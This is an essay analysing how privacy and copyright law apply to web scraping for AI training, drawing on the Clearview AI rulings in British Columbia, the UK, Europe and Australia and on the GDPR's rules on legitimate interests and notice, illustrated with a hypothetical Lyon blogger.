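Part of this reasoning applies to a developer of general AI models, which also collects data regardless of jurisdiction and makes money from the result. But the developer does not sell a way to look people up, and it could drop every Canadian domain and still train a capable model. A court may never need to decide whether the reasoning extends to a company with a popular chatbot, because such a company has customers in British Columbia, and Iyer treated doing business there as a sufficient connection.

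### Why Vermont's case ended differently

Two months earlier, the Vermont Superior Court had dismissed the state's case over the same scraping. Judge Richardson was ruling on his court's power over Clearview, whereas Iyer was ruling on the reach of a statute and could therefore consider the interests it protects. She noted that the Supreme Court of Canada treats the reach of a statute as a different inquiry from the one in conflict-of-laws cases, such as disputes about which court should hear a private claim.

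The procedure also differed. Vermont had to take Clearview to court, whereas in British Columbia Clearview itself went to court after the commissioner issued an order.

This explains only part of the difference. *Vance* also depended on where a statute applied, but the American judges looked at where the companies had acted, not where the people in the photographs lived. Iyer gave much more weight to the people the law protects, partly because Canadian courts treat privacy as a quasi-constitutional right.

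### What the GDPR counts as monitoring

The GDPR applies to any organisation that uses personal data in the context of an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office. Article 3(2) extends it to organisations with no establishment there if their use of data about people in the EU is "related to" offering those people goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour within the EU. The UK version applies the same rule to people in the UK. Both laws apply regardless of a person's nationality.

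The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, calls this the "targeting" criterion in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)*. Given that label, "we targeted no one" seems a natural answer, and it has some force against the first half of the rule. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that simply making a website available in Europe is not enough, but using a local language or currency may show that a company means to serve people there. Its example of monitoring is an advertising company that tracks somebody's browsing.

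Aim still matters for monitoring, but less. Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, says the test includes whether someone tracks people on the internet and whether profiling might follow. The EDPB adds that "monitoring" implies a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about behaviour, so a collector can still argue that it had no such purpose.

The "we targeted no one" defence has not worked for Clearview with European regulators. According to Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI’s recent fine*, the Dutch regulator relied on Clearview's database containing images of Dutch citizens, and treated collecting those images and their attached data as monitoring.

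### The Upper Tribunal's ruling

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued it with an enforcement notice. Clearview had no office in the country. A few British clients had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and run 721 searches, but by 2022 its clients were in the United States, Panama, Brazil and elsewhere. In October 2023 a lower tribunal held that the ICO had no power to issue either the fine or the notice. Ropes & Gray's *What the latest Clearview AI judgment tells us about behavioural monitoring* recounts that the tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring, but thought its clients' police and security work put the case outside the scope of data protection law.

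The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Everyone agreed that the UK could not regulate foreign governments' own use of the data, but the tribunal held that a private company does not share a government's immunity merely by selling it a service.

They then considered whether Clearview itself monitored anyone. Anya Proops, its barrister, argued that collecting pictures and indexing them by person is not monitoring until somebody analyses or uses the result. She said that nobody at Clearview could see the data, and that the system did not sort it by behaviour. Jamie Susskind, for the ICO, compared Clearview to a hotel that leaves a CCTV camera running in its lobby. He argued that the hotel is monitoring the people who pass through even if nobody watches the recording.

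The judges agreed with Susskind. In their view, what counts is that the hotel makes the recording so that someone can consult it if needed. They thought Proops's point about sorting was misconceived, because anyone who wanted to monitor people would file the material by person. They had an example in Clearview's material on one man, which filled about ninety pages of the hearing bundle. It showed him over time with the same child, with a handgun, performing music at a particular time and place, and in more than one police mugshot. Clearview's system had gathered and arranged this material before any client needed to ask about him.

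They concluded that monitoring includes "passive" collection, sorting and storage by machines, even if no human looks at the data, provided the collector does this with the idea that it or somebody else may later use the data for profiling.

The judges also held that Clearview would be covered even if only its clients did the monitoring, because its processing was "related to" theirs. Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on the ordinary meaning of those words. She asked for a narrower reading because the law was being applied abroad, and argued that a foreign supplier can't know what its clients do with search results. The judges kept to the ordinary meaning. The EDPB had said that the law would cover an American contractor that maintains an app with which a Canadian developer monitors people in the EU. As for what Clearview knew, its own "Lunch and Learn" marketing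 materials presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the ruling as potentially covering any foreign company whose processing assists the monitoring of people in the UK "in any manner". That reading seems too broad, because the judges relied on a finding that Clearview's database was very closely connected with what its clients did. Not every company whose data or software is used in an investigation has such a close connection to it.

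### The challenge in the Court of Appeal

Clearview won permission to appeal (Ashfords, *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, 2026). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment has been reported. The barristers for Clearview and the regulator belong to the same chambers, which announced the hearing in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). The notice describes the appeal as concerning both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, though a British ruling will not bind courts in the EU.

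The appeal has three grounds, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour. It also disputes that its processing is "related to" monitoring by its clients. Finally, it argues that even if the processing is related, the processing falls outside the law because it is part of a service to foreign states.

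The regulator defends the Upper Tribunal's ruling, supported by the charity Privacy International. Rijo had the charity's written argument but not Clearview's, so this account of Clearview's grounds of appeal comes from an opponent of the appeal. Privacy International says the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, because Clearview does not claim a government's immunity for its own activities.

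The first ground is therefore the important one for AI developers. If the court decides that Clearview does not monitor anyone, and Clearview loses only because its clients do, then automated collection and sorting will not count as monitoring in their own right. A developer without clients who track people would be considerably safer.

Clearview also says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is hard to reconcile with its position in British Columbia, where it called the faces from one place incidental. Both claims can be true only if Clearview can't pick out the British faces without losing a large part of the rest, in which case Iyer's reasoning also applies to the UK.

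### Training a language model from outside Europe

Suppose a developer in California trains a language model on a general web crawl. The developer has no European office, offers nothing to people in Europe and profiles nobody. The GDPR applies to it only if crawling or training counts as monitoring.

Some of the Upper Tribunal's reasoning supports this view. The crawl collects years of blog and forum posts about what people did and thought, and it makes no difference that only machines read them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation, warn that scraping could give a controller very detailed information about people "irrespective of whether it is intentional or not".

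The Upper Tribunal doubted that gathering behavioural data would be enough on its own. Clearview also sorted its data by person so that clients could look people up. A language-model developer sorts documents and never needs to bring together everything about one person. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) interprets the official guidance similarly, as mainly about tracking people and analysing or profiling their behaviour.

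*A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) describes the GDPR as covering foreign processing that is "aimed at individuals in the EU". That reading would help a developer who says it targeted no one, but it no longer describes the British position on monitoring. Clearview lost even though it did not single out people in the UK. Hong and colleagues describe the law more carefully, as covering foreign scrapers whose use of the data qualifies as monitoring or as offering services.

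Under the rulings so far, the Californian developer is probably outside the GDPR. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines say the GDPR will apply to scraping that involves personal data, but this describes the kind of activity covered, and a foreign company must still come within Article 3. The guidelines also classify scraping as targeted if it follows criteria such as a language or a web domain. The developer that fetches only Turkish pages would therefore be doing targeted scraping, but would not obviously be monitoring anyone.

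A customer might later use the model to compile a dossier on somebody in Paris. The Upper Tribunal said that profiling by another organisation can count, but it also considered the collector's purpose in holding the data, and profiling is only one of thousands of uses of a general model. A company that sold its model for background checks would be in a much weaker position. The publisher of an image set with the coordinates of every face might be too, if it knew that its users were building facial recognition systems.

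Once the developer offers a chatbot in Europe, even a free one, the rule on goods and services applies. The rule clearly covers what the company does with its users' data. It is less clear whether it covers people who have never used the chatbot but whose writing is in the training set. In *Soriano*, an earlier case that the Upper Tribunal discusses, Lord Justice Warby assumed that the person whose data is processed need not be the person offered the service, so long as the processing is related to the offer. He did not decide the point, because nobody had argued it. If he was right, a company that offers a chatbot in France may owe GDPR duties to French people who have never used it, because training the model is related to offering the chatbot.

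The territorial defence is therefore most useful to laboratories and dataset publishers with no European business. Large chatbot companies have users across Europe, and an office there could bring them under the GDPR whether or not they monitor people there.

### Laws that depend on where the copying happens

Australia's Privacy Act can apply to a foreign company that "carries on business" in Australia. In *Clearview AI Inc and Australian Information Commissioner* (2023), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that Clearview met this test even though it no longer had users there. Its crawler kept taking images from servers in Australia, and those images were the raw material of its business.

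In *Equustek* (2015), a British Columbia appeal judge had similarly reasoned that Google was carrying on part of its business in the province because its crawler collected data from websites there.

This approach could cover language-model developers more easily than the European one, because it does not require monitoring and almost any general crawler will request pages from servers in Australia. It also produces some odd results, since a photograph of someone in Sydney does not help establish the link if the server is in Oregon. Iyer avoided that problem by giving little weight to server location.

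Copyright depends more on where the copying takes place. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London for using its photographs. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

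A person in one of those photographs who complained under the GDPR would not face Getty's difficulty. If the developer was established in the UK and used her data in the context of that establishment, the law would apply wherever the computers were.

In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, a group of Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles. OpenAI objected that it had done its crawling and training elsewhere. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice held in November 2025 that it could hear the case, partly because OpenAI does business in the province. That gives the court power over OpenAI, but the publishers may still have to show that Canadian copyright law covers what OpenAI did on machines abroad. British Columbia has almost the reverse problem, since the statute applied there but it is difficult to get the company to obey.

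### Fines and deletion orders abroad

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The French regulator added €5.2 million the following year because the company had not complied with its order. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. With the British penalty, which is still under appeal, the total is a little over €100 million.

European fines against Clearview are hard to collect because the company has no European office whose assets a regulator could seize, and American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties. In October 2025, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the EU's fines and bans and that regulators had found no way to enforce them. Austrian law makes some deliberate data protection violations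 a crime, so the managers could in principle face prison, and travelling to Europe would become risky for them. The complaint is a request for prosecutors to act and does not itself charge anyone.

Australia's regulator won the main argument about jurisdiction against Clearview, but announced in August 2024 that it would not put further resources into pursuing the company.

In British Columbia, Clearview told the commissioners in 2021 that it could not comply with their recommendations on collection and deletion. It later objected in court that the order's "best efforts" wording was too vague because it did not specify whether repeating the Illinois measures would be enough. Iyer upheld the wording because it would require Clearview to engage with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do. This is a sensible approach to a company that wants to stay in the province, but Clearview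 has already left, and the ruling gives the commissioner nothing of Clearview's to seize.

The clearest geographical limits on Clearview's database came from Illinois, where the company was sued in its own country and agreed to a settlement. European privacy law is much easier to enforce against an AI company with paying subscribers in Europe than against Clearview, because the AI company has revenue there to lose. A foreign privacy law may fully apply to a developer with no business outside the United States but have little effect on it.

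## Consent and notice under European law

A developer covered by the GDPR needs a legal ground for using each person's data, and it must normally tell the person that it has the data. The law recognises six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. A company that copies billions of pages has trouble meeting both duties because it does not know whose data the pages contain. European regulators accept that this difficulty is real, but they have been less clear about how far it should excuse a developer from these duties.

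An ordinary blog post shows how the rules work. Suppose a woman in Lyon blogs under her own name, and in 2014 she wrote about restoring her late father's fishing boat with her brother. The post names her brother and their village, and includes her email address. Anyone can read it, and the site's robots.txt file does not disallow crawling. A developer with an office in Paris copies the post as part of a bulk collection and trains a chatbot on it.

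### Why developers do not ask for consent

The developer does not know the blogger exists, so it can hardly ask for her consent. According to the EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scraping, people do not consent to a company scraping their data by putting it on an open page, and a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent either. In *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, the UK regulator, the ICO, points out that people must be able to withdraw consent, and that a developer might have to retrain its model to honour a withdrawal.

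The ICO also rules out the other grounds, except legitimate interests. The blogger has no contract with the developer, no law requires the developer to scrape, and training a chatbot does not protect anyone's life. A public task must be set out in law or form part of an official role, which excludes commercial developers.

Some national authorities would allow scraping for AI training only with prior consent, according to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*. The French regulator, CNIL, and the EDPB do not take that position.

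Most regulators don't insist on consent, because asking everyone is impracticable. But the developer still needs a legal ground for the collection, and the only one left is legitimate interests. If the collection fails that test, it is unlawful, however hard it would have been to get consent.

### The developer's interest, and whether it needs the post

The test has three parts. The developer must have a legitimate interest, the developer must need personal data to pursue it, and the blogger's own interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) sets out how national regulators should apply the test to AI models. CNIL published its own guidance in June 2025, followed by an English version, *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026).

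The interest itself is rarely a problem. It must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Offering a chatbot qualifies, and CNIL notes that a purely commercial interest can too, citing a 2024 EU Court of Justice ruling on the Dutch tennis association. A developer that doesn't yet know how its model will be used can state whether its aim in building it is, for example, commercial or scientific. But CNIL gives less weight to an interest as broad as providing new services to users, and the ICO expects developers to produce evidence of benefits, because innovation is not automatically good for society.

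Necessity is harder to show. The use of personal data must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive method that would work as well. The chatbot would be just as good without this particular post, or without almost any other single post in the crawl, although a developer that left them all out might have no chatbot. In its opinion, the EDPB avoids this problem by asking regulators to consider how much personal data the developer plans to use, and whether a model trained on less of it, or none, would serve the purpose.

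When the ICO opened a consultation in January 2024, it thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraped data. Technology companies agreed, saying that only scraping supplies enough text, with enough variety to avoid bias. The creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers, some of which collect it openly from the people concerned. The ICO now calls the question unsettled and expects developers to explain why other sources are unsuitable.

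A developer could also keep a text but replace the names in it. The EDPB's opinion suggests substituting invented names and email addresses for real ones, and says this may work particularly well for language models. That weakens OpenAI's point that its models may use personal information to learn how names and addresses work in language, since invented ones would probably teach a model as much. The practical objection is again the cost of running good detectors on a whole crawl.

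Having no target hurts the developer most under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which allows a controller to use only the personal data it needs. The EDPB's guidelines accept that very large datasets can comply, but say that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial to passing the necessity test. Before crawling, the developer should decide what data it can do without. It should filter out material such as bank details and location data where it can, and leave out sites used mainly by children. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* reports that CNIL treats similar steps as mandatory, along with deleting irrelevant data once the developer spots it.

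Both regulators also expect developers to stay away from sites that refuse crawlers. The EDPB has become stricter about this since its 2024 opinion, which listed respect for robots.txt among the safeguards that might help a developer. Its 2026 guidelines include it among the steps a controller should take to comply with data minimisation. CNIL's *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a dossier on ways of refusing crawlers, describes these methods as fallible and unsuited to personal data.

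A developer that simply let its crawler follow links can't show that it made any of these choices. It might tell a court that it ranked hosts by their links and took no account of people, which would be good evidence that it targeted no one. But a data protection regulator could use the same evidence to show that the developer never considered which personal data it needed.

### Weighing one blogger against the developer

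Indiscriminate collection both helps and hurts the developer in the last part of the test. In its opinion, the EDPB tells regulators to consider how much data the developer holds about each person and whether it combines that data with other sources. Both factors favour the developer here, because it has one post about a boat, which its software sorts by topic and quality, and it does not try to find out what else the blogger has written. CNIL accepts that the effect on people will sometimes be slight and gives the example of an auto-completion feature in a text editor.

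But the opinion's list also includes the number of people affected and the total volume of data. The opinion says that scraping without enough safeguards can have significant effects on people, partly because the collection is indiscriminate. One such effect is that people may post less, or say less when they do, if they believe companies will copy whatever they post. This can happen without anyone singling out the blogger. The developer has to justify the whole crawl, even if her individual complaint is weak.

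The French decision against Clearview shows why it matters whether a company singles people out. According to Mondaq, CNIL found Clearview's collection of biometric data intrusive, massive and disproportionate to the company's commercial interests. The finding of intrusiveness does not easily apply to a language-model developer, but the developer can't claim that its collection is any less massive.

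The balance also depends on what the blogger could reasonably expect. Both the EDPB and CNIL regard an article on an open blog as more public than a restricted post on a social network. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says, people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. CNIL penalised the company Kaspr for exceeding these expectations by collecting contact details that LinkedIn users had chosen to restrict.

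The rule of thumb works better for a post from last month than for one from 2014. The EDPB reasons that, after the recent growth of generative AI, people may know that third parties collect what they publish. Few bloggers could have known that twelve years ago. In explaining why consent won't work, the ICO says that people could not have anticipated this use when they first provided their data. It seems a lot to ask that bloggers take down old posts they have probably forgotten, even though they have had several years to do so.

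Her brother has a better argument than she does. He published nothing, so the rule of thumb does not apply to him, and he may not know that the post exists. The EDPB's opinion is that regulators should consider whether people are aware that their data is online.

If the balancing test goes against the developer, it can try to change the result with safeguards that go beyond its ordinary legal duties. The EDPB's suggestions include an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts, a delay between collection and training so that they have time to object, and public details of the datasets used. Even without these safeguards, the blogger has a right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interests, although the developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. Objecting after training may achieve little, because developers cannot easily remove one person's data from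 a finished model.

In one CNIL example, a company would probably fail because it indiscriminately collects images from many websites, does not exclude categories such as pornographic sites, takes no steps against memorisation and states its purpose vaguely. In another, a company developing a text generator may generally pass if it uses only open sources where the people concerned have clearly made the content public themselves. It must also leave out works whose owners object to text and data mining, limit memorisation, help people exercise their rights and publish a clear account of its sources. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines contain almost the same passing example.

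A general web crawl doesn't fit that example. The blogger's account of her own summer might, but the naming of her brother wouldn't, and neither would the news article that put a high-school student's name into CommonPool. A crawl contains both sorts of material, and the developer would need to read each page closely to separate them. The regulators' clearest example of lawful scraping is therefore a dataset selected with some care.

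Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB's guidelines for acknowledging that a controller may not know what it has collected, and that developers cannot yet easily remove what a model has learned. But it criticises them for not always adjusting the requirements to match. The criticism has some force, since a duty nobody can perform doesn't protect anyone. But if companies had lighter duties when they knew less about their data, they would have a good reason not to look at it.

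### Telling people afterwards

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from a source other than the person the data is about. The controller must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, which legal ground it relies on, what rights the person has and, where fairness requires it, where it found the data. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) gives a deadline of at most one month after the controller obtains the data.

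The ICO calls scraping for generative AI "invisible processing" because it happens without people knowing, and classes it as high-risk. This also undermines the developer's legal ground for scraping, because the blogger can't object to something she has never heard of. The ICO warns that a developer whose poor transparency stops people from using their rights will struggle to pass the balancing test. It found that many developers were not meeting even their basic duties under Article 14. EM Law (2026) still described this as the regulator's position in May 2026.

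Developers need the exemption in Article 14(5)(b), under which a controller does not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort. The controller must then protect them in other ways, which always include making the information public, usually on its website.

The EDPB says that a controller should weigh the effort of telling people against how not knowing would affect them. The controller does this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. The exemption from giving notice mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular, and the EDPB says that controllers with other purposes should not rely on it routinely. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB had already said that developers could use the exemption only where they fully met its conditions.

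The examples in the guidelines are more lenient toward developers than those warnings suggest. In one, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum pages without direct identifiers. The data may cover millions of people, and the EDPB considers individual notice disproportionate. In another, a developer takes recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 users, with their full names and email addresses, and must write to each user.

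The boat post lies between the two. It is old and comes from an enormous crawl, but it includes a name and an email address. The developer in the EDPB's exempt example also leaves out pages where people are directly identifiable, which would exclude this post. CNIL wants a case-by-case decision for directly identifiable data, including whether to look for people's contact details or reach them through the website. But it thinks individual notice will usually be disproportionate for a language model built from harmless data on a large number of sites, if people are bound to know that the data is public. It mentions open encyclopedias, whose contributors know that they are writing for everyone. The blogger probably knows that her post is public, but her brother may not know that it is.

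CNIL accepts a public notice that names categories of website, such as national news sites or specialist forums, when there are very many sources. The EDPB asks for as full a list as possible, with reasons for any gaps, and recommends making the web addresses searchable. The blogger could check a searchable list for her own site, but she would learn almost nothing from a notice that mentions "blogs". In either case, she would need a reason to visit the developer's privacy page.

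### Millions of letters in Poland

A developer that chose to copy billions of pages is in an awkward position if it then argues that it has too many people to inform. The GDPR gives this argument some support, because Recital 62, an explanatory passage, lists the number of data subjects among the factors to consider. But CNIL says that volume alone is not enough to presume that notice would be disproportionate, and a Polish company lost a case in which it relied heavily on the cost of informing so many people.

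Bisnode, a data broker, took details of sole traders and other people in business from public registers and used them for trade reports and contact lists. It emailed those whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website. It sent nothing to about 6.5 million others, for whom it had a telephone number or postal address, according to Inside Privacy's *Polish Supervisory Authority Issues GDPR Fine for Data Scraping Without Informing Individuals*. Bisnode said registered letters alone would cost more than €7.8 million. In March 2019 the Polish regulator fined it about €220,000 and gave it three months to inform the people whose contact details it held.

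The regulator pointed out that the law did not require registered post. IAPP's *Polish DPA's first fine* objects that ordinary letters would still have cost at least 70 to 80% of the original estimate, which was close to the company's annual revenue. It adds that the regulator barely explained why this was proportionate. The regulator's answer seems to have been that a data broker should have allowed for the cost of notifying people in its business model, a view reported in Bird & Bird's *A million PLN fine for GDPR*.

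Poland's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed Bisnode's appeal in September 2023. According to *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023), a statement from the Polish regulator UODO, the judges held that courts should read the exemption narrowly and, as a rule, apply it to public purposes such as research and archives. Bisnode had partly won in a lower court, which cancelled the order concerning people who were no longer in business, for whom the company said it had no current addresses. That court also cancelled the fine, because its size depended on how many people the breach affected. The regulator had to reconsider both.

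The case counts against any commercial developer whose only reason for not notifying people is the cost. It counts less against a developer that has no contact details, because the Polish regulator accepted that Bisnode did not have to search other sources for the details of people it could not already reach. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people has no duty to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. The Paris developer would argue that it has no list of bloggers and should not have to make one.

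The developer does have email addresses, though, scattered through the text, as Subramani and colleagues found in the Pile. Software can extract them, and an email costs far less than a letter. Many addresses would be out of date, and others would belong to a company or to someone the page doesn't describe. The developer would also have to compile a register of people solely to notify them, which is a poor way to protect their privacy. These are decent reasons for not writing to everyone, but they are less persuasive from a developer that already runs software over the whole dataset to find and mask email addresses.

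A collector can cite the scale of its dataset as a reason for not notifying people under Article 14 of the GDPR, but it needs something more, such as a lack of usable contact details or evidence that the data is harmless. When applying Article 14, the regulator mostly accepts the size of the dataset as given. The decision to collect on that scale is easier to challenge under the necessity test, where the issue is whether the developer needed so much personal data at all.

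### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The Italian regulator, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, a few months after its launch. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not been properly transparent with users. The regulator also accused the company of failing to report a data breach. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) adds that OpenAI had to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

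The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it entirely on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. The court appears to have annulled the decision because, under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases.

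The annulment removed what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI. Critics can no longer cite the fine as a precedent against OpenAI, but the judgment does not amount to approval of the company's training. Developers and data subjects must now rely mainly on regulators' interpretation of the law, set out in guidance that does not bind the courts.

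### Joint statements and the Digital Omnibus

Some of that guidance comes from groups that include regulators outside Europe. In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, issued a joint statement on scraping. They said that privacy law generally applies to personal information on public pages, and that social media companies and other websites must protect it from unlawful scraping. In October 2024, sixteen authorities signed a follow-up, which added that companies must comply with privacy law when they use personal information, including information from their own platforms, to develop language models.

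These statements mostly put pressure on the websites that hold the data. That would do little to help the blogger, whose site may be little more than a template and a password. Another joint statement in February 2026, which the EDPB cites, dealt with AI-generated images of real people, such as intimate pictures made without their consent.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation that would add an Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would confirm that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's own. It would also require safeguards, including data minimisation when the developer chooses its sources, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. A separate provision would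 cover sensitive data that remains in a dataset by accident.

The change would be smaller for developers than it sounds, because the EDPB, CNIL and the ICO already accept that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, and the balancing test would remain. Developers would mainly gain certainty, since a regulator could no longer insist on consent as a general rule. The blogger would gain a stronger right to object, because the developer could not override her objection with compelling grounds of its own, but she would still have to find out that the developer had her post.

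The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the Omnibus before it takes effect, and the EDPB was still applying the existing text in its guidelines of July 2026. The EDPB invited public comments on those guidelines until 30 October. According to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), the final version will probably contain small but important clarifications and no major change of approach.

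## Public information in North American law

European regulators treat a name on a public web page as personal data and require the collector to justify using it. Many North American privacy laws have a publicly available exception, which removes the duty to get consent for information already open to the public. A collector covered by the exception therefore does not have to explain why it could not ask the people in its data. But the laws differ on what counts as public, and a page that anyone can open does not always qualify.

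### Three American statutes

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law for businesses, defines personal information broadly but excludes public information. Information is public if it comes from government records, or if the business has a reasonable basis to believe that the consumer or "widely distributed media" lawfully made it available to the general public. It is also public if the consumer shared it with someone without restricting it to a specific audience, and that person made it available. The Act separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

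If the Lyon blogger and her brother lived in California, her post about the fishing boat would almost certainly be public information. His part in it probably would be too, since he spent the summer with her and presumably set no conditions on what she could tell people. They would lose their say over the collection and also the rights to see and delete what a business holds, which apply only to personal information. Since January 2025 the Act has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but that does not help the siblings if the post was never personal information.

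Colorado's exclusion is narrower, covering government records and information that a company reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. The blogger published her own details, but her brother didn't make his public, so his are still personal data. Colorado generally requires consent only for sensitive data such as health information, so the law would protect him most if the post had mentioned an illness.

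Both statutes refer to what a company reasonably believes, a test that is awkward to apply to a bulk collector that has formed no belief about any particular page. The collector would presumably argue that the absence of a login is a sufficient basis for belief. That inference is fair for the blogger but poor for her brother, because the page shows that he didn't write it.

Face data gets more protection. California does not count biometric information as public if a business collected it without the consumer's knowledge. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has no exception for publicly available information. Before a private company obtains a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The Act's definition of biometric identifiers excludes photographs themselves, but courts have applied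 the Act to measurements that software takes from photographs, so posting a picture does not give a company permission to measure the face in it.

This rule does not apply to a crawler that collects only text. It probably doesn't apply to a company that trains an image generator on ordinary photographs either, unless the company also extracts face measurements, as IBM did for its Diversity in Faces dataset.

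### Social media posts in British Columbia

Canadian privacy statutes are based on consent. British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act, for example, forbids organisations to collect, use or disclose personal information without consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers publications available to the public, in print or online, and lists magazines, books and newspapers as examples. Clearview argued that this exception covered blogs, social media and every other public website. The provincial commissioner disagreed. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that the Act applied to Clearview and upheld the commissioner's reading of the exception.

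The judges had to decide whether the commissioner's interpretation was reasonable, which is an easier test to meet than whether it was the best one. Clearview argued that the Act gives equal weight to individuals' right to protect their information and organisations' right to use it. Justice Iyer found no authority for that. In her view, the Act balances an individual's right against an organisation's need, so the commissioner could interpret exceptions to the right narrowly.

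She then reasoned that anything a court adds to the exception's list of magazines, books and newspapers must be of the same kind. Social media differs from those publications because most of its content is created by users, not authors. That difference remains even when a newspaper posts its articles on Facebook or lets readers comment below them. The other exceptions were also narrow. They cover official registries, and telephone and professional directories from which people can have their details left out.

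This reasoning fits Facebook better than it fits the boat post. A personal blog has an author, as a book does, and its readers contribute a few comments at most. But the commissioners had also rejected Clearview's argument as applied to blogs, because they thought it would turn all publicly accessible online content into a publication and undermine people's control over their information at its source.

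The exception can also leave people in the news with less protection than people who post about themselves. British Columbia's wording does not require that the person supplied the information, although the federal and Alberta versions do. In British Columbia, the consent rule might therefore not protect the high-school student whose attendance at a queer event reached CommonPool through a news article, although it would still protect a classmate who announced her own attendance on Instagram.

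The Act also limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, which was a second problem for Clearview. The commissioner had found that Clearview's purposes were unrelated to why people posted their pictures, and that it took the pictures from third parties that did not know about the collection. Its use of the pictures could lead to embarrassment, investigation or prosecution. It also exposed people to misidentification and data breaches, although the vast majority would never be involved in a crime.

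Clearview said its purpose was law enforcement and complained that the commissioner had misdescribed it. It also complained that she had in effect condemned all commercial purposes. Iyer replied that selling personal information to the police is a commercial purpose, and that the decision did not rule out others. She also noted that Clearview had disclaimed responsibility for what happened to anyone the police later prosecuted, which makes it hard for the company to claim law enforcement as its purpose.

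In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). By early June both sides had filed their arguments, but the court's docket showed no decision.

### Alberta's concern for search engines

Clearview had raised much the same points in Alberta. According to Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025), it also argued there that the commissioner's interpretation of the province's privacy law breached the right to freedom of expression in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

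Alberta's exception for publications used the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper". The exception applied only if one could reasonably assume that the person concerned had provided the information. In May 2025, Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench accepted that the commissioner had reasonably interpreted the exception as excluding social media. He then had to decide whether the exception, interpreted that way, was constitutional.

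According to Teresa Scassa in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Feasby noted that a bot, not a person, collects Clearview's data, but held that the Charter may protect scraping that is part of a process leading to the expression of meaning. Clearview had stopped offering its service in Canada, so its expression now arguably took place elsewhere. Feasby still let the company rely on the Charter because it had operated in Alberta before and could return.

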